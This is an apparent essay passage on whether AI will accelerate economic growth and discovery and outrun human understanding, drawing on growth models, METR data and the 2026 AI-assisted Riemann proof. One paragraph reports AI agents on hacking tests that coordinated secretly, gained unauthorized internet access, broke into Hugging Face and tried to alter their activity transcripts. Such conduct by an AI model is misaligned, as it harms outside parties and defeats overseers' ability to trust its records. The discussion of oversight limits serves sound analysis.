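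Jones and Tonetti therefore built a second model, in which automation also speeds up the search for ideas. They ran it with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have in American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

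So even a model built to show how bottlenecks slow growth can produce a singularity not much later than Roodman's 2047. The main question is whether history is a good guide to how quickly AI will take over new tasks. Both speeds come from past decades, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks industries had automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. The two sides mostly agree that an explosion requires machines to do nearly everything, but disagree about when that will happen.

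### Signs in the economic statistics

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed using ordinary economic data to check whether a singularity is approaching. If information can easily replace labour, energy and materials, growth should speed up as computing gets cheaper. If it can't, better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy as a whole. Before a singularity, productivity growth should be rising, and the share of income going to owners of capital should be climbing towards 100 percent.

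Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth was slowing, and Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as contradicted by the data. One indicator, capital's share of income, has since moved in the direction a singularity requires. It rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data for American business. At that pace, it would take almost 150 more years to reach 100 percent.

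These tests could detect an explosion that was already spreading through the economy, but they provide little evidence about one that starts inside a few AI companies. Even doubling those companies' research speed would hardly affect national productivity figures.

### How quickly people adopt new technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their factories around them. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy.

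Some delays have nothing to do with technology, so smarter researchers would not shorten them. After Pfizer announced the final trial results for its Covid vaccine, almost a month passed before the American regulator's advisers met to discuss emergency approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

The comparison with electricity is weaker for AI that can do a whole job. A company might give such a system an employee's account and instructions without reorganising anything, and the system could help with any reorganising that was still needed. Slow adoption also does little to delay AI research itself, because AI companies are the first to use their own systems. Slow adoption is still a good reason to expect a gap, perhaps a long one, between an explosion in AI and an explosion in the economy.

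### What has sped up so far

In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared rates of public discovery before and after the start of the year. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. The clearest change was in computer security:

| Software | Security flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Yearly pace relative to 2025 |
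|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm AI's role in 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's flaws came with any mention of AI. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also grew much more slowly, although attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

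In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. New papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that individual papers across several fields contained more results than before. METR also counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, but called this weak evidence. The much bigger proofs of the autumn came after METR's study and make the case for acceleration in mathematics far stronger.

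The third result fits poorly with the idea that AI speeds up whatever a computer can check. METR looked at seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace, even though a computer can easily test each new version by playing it 20,000 times against an old one. Secrecy might hide faster progress in the algorithms that AI companies use, but not in Stockfish, which anyone can inspect. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws than on using it to improve these algorithms, or that some problems suit AI less well.

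Software development shows where gains can disappear between the work and its use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

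| Measure | Relative to programmers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180 percent rise in commits led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. That is even lower than the figure Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

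These figures are good evidence that weak links matter today. We can't tell from them how long the links will last, since an agent that could review code reliably would remove one. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, including the code AI companies use to improve their models.

### Which fields could move first?

According to Benjamin Jones (2025), the speed-up in any field depends on how many of its research tasks AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. By that standard, mathematics, programming and computer security should speed up most, followed by subjects such as computational biology, in which simulations can replace many experiments. Easy-to-check results make rapid progress possible but don't guarantee it, as the chess engine Stockfish shows.

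Medicine will probably be slower, because designing a drug instantly would not shorten its trials. AI could still help a great deal by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, and companies could run more trials at once. But they would still have to recruit volunteers, and measuring a drug's effects after five years would still require a trial at least that long.

Particle physicists have to wait for machines to be built, and new power stations need land, permission and construction crews. Delays like these also affect faster-moving fields such as AI, because AI companies need electricity and chips to keep growing.

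Harm may come sooner than benefits. Jones notes that a useful product needs every link in a chain to work, while an attacker only has to break one. An AI that is superhuman at programming but ordinary at everything else could help someone break into the financial system long before AI could run a bank. METR also found the sharpest rise in discoveries in security.

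## Could progress outrun human understanding?

Mathematics has sped up more clearly than most other fields, and in November 2026 it produced a famous result that nobody could explain. In the singularity that Ulam and Vinge described, people could no longer follow progress in any field. Failing to follow progress can mean that people can't predict what comes next, can't keep up with the volume of new work, or could never understand the results however long they had. Doctors, for example, can't keep up with every new medical paper, but most could understand almost any one of them given a free week.

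### Predicting a cleverer mind

As a young writer, Vinge wanted to write about a man with greatly amplified intelligence, but the magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. To predict what the character would do, the author would have to be as clever as the character, which is the idea behind the event horizon claim. In chess, for example, a beginner who could predict every move that the program Stockfish will make could play those moves and be as strong as Stockfish.

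A beginner playing chess against Stockfish can't predict its moves, but can predict with near certainty that it will win. This only requires knowing the program's goal and the rules that limit it. Similarly, people who asked a superhuman engineer for a lighter aircraft wing could expect to get one, and could rule out a perpetual-motion machine, without foreseeing the design. Vinge's argument shows that the moves of a smarter mind are unpredictable, but not that the future as a whole is.

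The reply depends on knowing the goal, though, and sometimes the steps toward it matter more than the outcome. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. An observer who knew the goal would have predicted the attempt at a proof but missed the conversion of the solar system, which matters far more.

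The real proof arrived on 20 November 2026 and left the solar system alone. Mathematicians had believed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they were right about the outcome, but the date surprised nearly everyone. These forecasts come from Understanding AI and from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, 35 days before | Needs something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050" |
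| Metaculus, one week before | 2035 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 10% chance of a solution to any further Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 |
| Claude, asked about a 40-day window | 0.05% |

A few people did better. Matt Schwartz won $200 on a bet made in December 2024, and a pseudonymous writer posted fiction in July that set the event on 21 November. With so many people guessing, somebody was likely to be close. After the announcement, the odds on one prediction market rose in about a week from 5 percent to more than 50 percent that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks the old figure was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

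A missed date is weak evidence for Vinge's claim, because forecasters have often misjudged the timing of purely human inventions. The evidence would be stronger if forecasters with good records became steadily worse at short-range questions about outcomes as AI took over more of the work. One surprise in mathematics doesn't establish that, and forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted results on several AI benchmarks well. Some AI researchers nevertheless feel that they are close to the limit of what they can foresee. One scientist at a leading company told Field and colleagues that "singularity" was a good term, even though people mock it. The scientist thought of it as an event horizon and could not picture what it would look like to build something that improved itself so quickly.

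### Keeping up with the volume

The claim about volume is easier to test. If it is true, the amount of unexamined work should grow, and people should discover mistakes later or not at all.

Mathematics already has a backlog of unchecked results. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects open questions, contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that many are probably correct, but that no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and several of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with backlogs at every later stage, from checking proofs and writing them up to refereeing them and working them into textbooks.

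The evidence from programming is more reassuring, since one firm doubled its output without an obvious fall in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise. But the firm could revert only the faults that somebody noticed. The share reverted would stay at 2% if the share of faulty changes rose from 4% to 8% while hurried reviewers noticed a quarter of the faults instead of half. Even if the share reverted is constant, twice as many changes means twice as many reverts. The study also doesn't show what would happen if output rose tenfold.

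A backlog would matter most in AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose both opportunities to catch mistakes and the expertise to recognise them. These losses reinforce each other, since researchers mostly learn what a failing experiment looks like by running experiments. AI systems could check the work, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

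One example shows why reading agents' records may not be enough. OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. If an agent can alter its records, a reviewer could read every line and still be misled.

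Companies will also be tempted to review less. A professor told Field and colleagues that once AI systems can run whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove the humans. Outsiders could fall behind even sooner. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected companies to release them to the public.

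### How many models in one policy year?

In the projection by Chan and colleagues, a year of progress at today's pace eventually takes about five weeks. A government that reviews its AI rules once a year would then face about ten years of progress between reviews (52 / 5 = 10.4). If a company would release a new generation of models every six months at today's pace, it would release one every two and a half weeks at the faster pace, or about 21 between reviews. Even the 15 days' public notice that American vaccine advisers needed for a meeting would cover about five months of progress.

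If each generation needed a new three-month training run, a company that trained its models one after another could finish only four in a year. At the same accelerated pace of progress, each model would improve on the last by more than two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate. Regulators would have fewer models to examine, but they would have to understand much larger jumps between them. To produce 21 generations in a year, the company would have to shorten its training runs or keep improving models it had already trained.

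Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. They also suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which would keep the number of AI generations each review must cover manageable. If governments can enforce such a limit, they have partial control over whether human understanding falls behind.

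### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks. He released 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

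According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step relies on calculus and fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that step with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

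The next day, volunteers from the projects that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. **The statement is the right one.** Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
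3. **It proves exactly that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Persuasive writing by Claude could not have gotten a false proof past these checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the core of Lean is a small program that applies basic rules of logic literally, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in the others. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

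An earlier case took far longer to settle. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that equal spheres cannot be stacked more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 percent sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales began a computer check in 2003 and finished it in 2014. Most of that work was translating the argument into a form a computer could read, a step that Claude had already done for the Riemann proof.

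### Knowing that and knowing why

A proof can establish that something is true without giving much idea of why. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16). Algebra proves this. If the first n of them add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². Every step is correct, but a reader may still not see why the result holds. A picture explains it better. Adding an L-shaped row along two sides of a square of dots makes the next larger square, and the L always contains the next odd number of dots. The picture also suggests what to try next, such as building up a cube in the same way, with layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots.

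At first, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but not why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Knowing that it is true is still valuable, because hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis and their conclusions no longer depend on a guess. But mathematicians had also valued the problem because they expected a solution to bring new ideas that would work elsewhere, and people must understand the proof to extract those ideas.

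In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight, so the AI's result isn't one. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but redefining the word doesn't make the theorem any less certain. Tao makes a similar but more useful complaint by dividing the work into five stages: someone finds a proof, checks it, and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians absorb it, and finally it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest. Tao thinks the last stage is the most valuable, and many applications have to wait for it.

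The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, apply this distinction in their rules for 2027. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, by its programme committee, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. A video is an imperfect test, since an author could memorise an AI-written explanation, but it requires someone to take public responsibility for the paper. The cap protects the reviewers' time. A group of theory faculty has separately urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works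 and test how well the candidate understands them.

### How quickly did people catch up?

On 25 November, five days after the original proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter ones, again with Claude's help. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes their method. Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, which removed only about 8 percent. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications throughout, and repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and no mathematician had read the new version through when it came out.

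Alpöge had written that a full account would take more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later he said this was a joke and that the code contained many unnecessary detours. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page account of the ideas, though parts were still missing.

By 1 December Rubinstein had explained the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are very highly divisible, then set this against a limit on their size. A simple example of this conflict is that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than a number that divides it. Two other write-ups cover the proof in 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had reviewed either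 in full.

Before the Riemann proof appeared, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguished proofs that nobody has explained well from proofs too complex to read in a lifetime. His comments are in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a collection of mathematicians' views. Reading a proof that really was 250,000 pages long would take 68 years at ten pages a day. The Riemann proof looks much more like the badly explained kind, since an outline of its reasoning appeared within two weeks. It is good evidence that discovery can get ahead of understanding for a while, but it does little to show that people could never catch up.

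AI proofs may be harder to follow than human ones even when they are well written. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof relied on. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and they were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. But people can still understand a proof that takes an unfamiliar approach, especially in school geometry.

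### Three reasons for hope, and where they run out

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes a while to discover which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. This is why mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof within a day. But Lean can only confirm that an argument proves a given statement, and people still have to decide whether it is the right statement. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but nobody knows how to express "this AI system will behave well when no one is watching" in code, so a computer has nothing to check. AI research falls in between. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it can't certify that the model has learned what its makers intended.

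Proofs also tend to get shorter once people work on them. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed its argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. But this doesn't always happen. In 1976 a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any flat map by working through a huge number of cases, and Tao points out that there is still no conceptually clear proof.

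The third hope is that AI will do the teaching. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that AI could explain the steps that papers now leave to the reader, in a form that people can read and a computer can verify. The physicist Adam Brown, who works at Google DeepMind, expects AI eventually to explain mathematics better than people do. Results so far are mixed. Tao finds that AI-written proofs give too much space to trivial points and too little to the new ideas. He also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When human authors struggle with a step, the text usually shows some sign of it, which helps readers see where to slow down.

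A polished explanation can make readers feel they understand more than they do. In mathematics, they can test their understanding by following the formal proof or solving a related problem. But if an AI explains why its new training method is safe, overseers may have no independent way to tell whether the explanation is true or merely persuasive.

People also need a reason to do the slow work of understanding AI's results. Filipe Campante, an economist, argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that knowledge is of little use until somebody understands it, so experts who can interpret AI's results may become more valuable. That would be a strong incentive as long as people apply the results themselves. It would weaken if AI systems could turn a new theorem directly into a working chip or a faster training method, which companies might prefer if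 they were in a hurry.

### Is anything beyond human minds?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way. In his view, a mind can either create new explanations or it can't, and there is no higher kind of mind whose explanations we couldn't understand. A superhuman AI could think faster and remember more, but people can also add speed and memory by using computers.

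Philosophers had already given reasons to doubt Deutsch's claim that a mind able to create explanations can understand any explanation. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and that our own minds presumably have limits too. Deutsch can answer that rats and monkeys don't create explanations. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) gives an example that is harder to dismiss, that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand the general theory of relativity. Nine-year-olds do create explanations, so this ability seems not to guarantee that a mind can follow every explanation. Deutsch could say that they lack only speed and memory, which tools might supply, but nobody has built a tool that does this.

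Mathematical logic sets another kind of limit, because within any standard system of axioms, some short statements have proofs but none short enough for a person to read. This follows from the fact that no formula can take the length of a statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement has a proof by trying every argument up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. Deutsch could reply that a proof too long to read isn't an explanation, but then his claim becomes very hard to test, because anything people fail to understand might have no explanation.

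Good evidence against Deutsch would be a result that AI systems could use and explain to one another, but that able people failed to grasp after years of teaching. No such result is known. Even if Deutsch is right, his argument puts no limit on how long understanding might take. If five weeks brought as much progress as a year does today, people who needed two years to understand a discovery would by then be behind by about 21 years of progress at today's pace.
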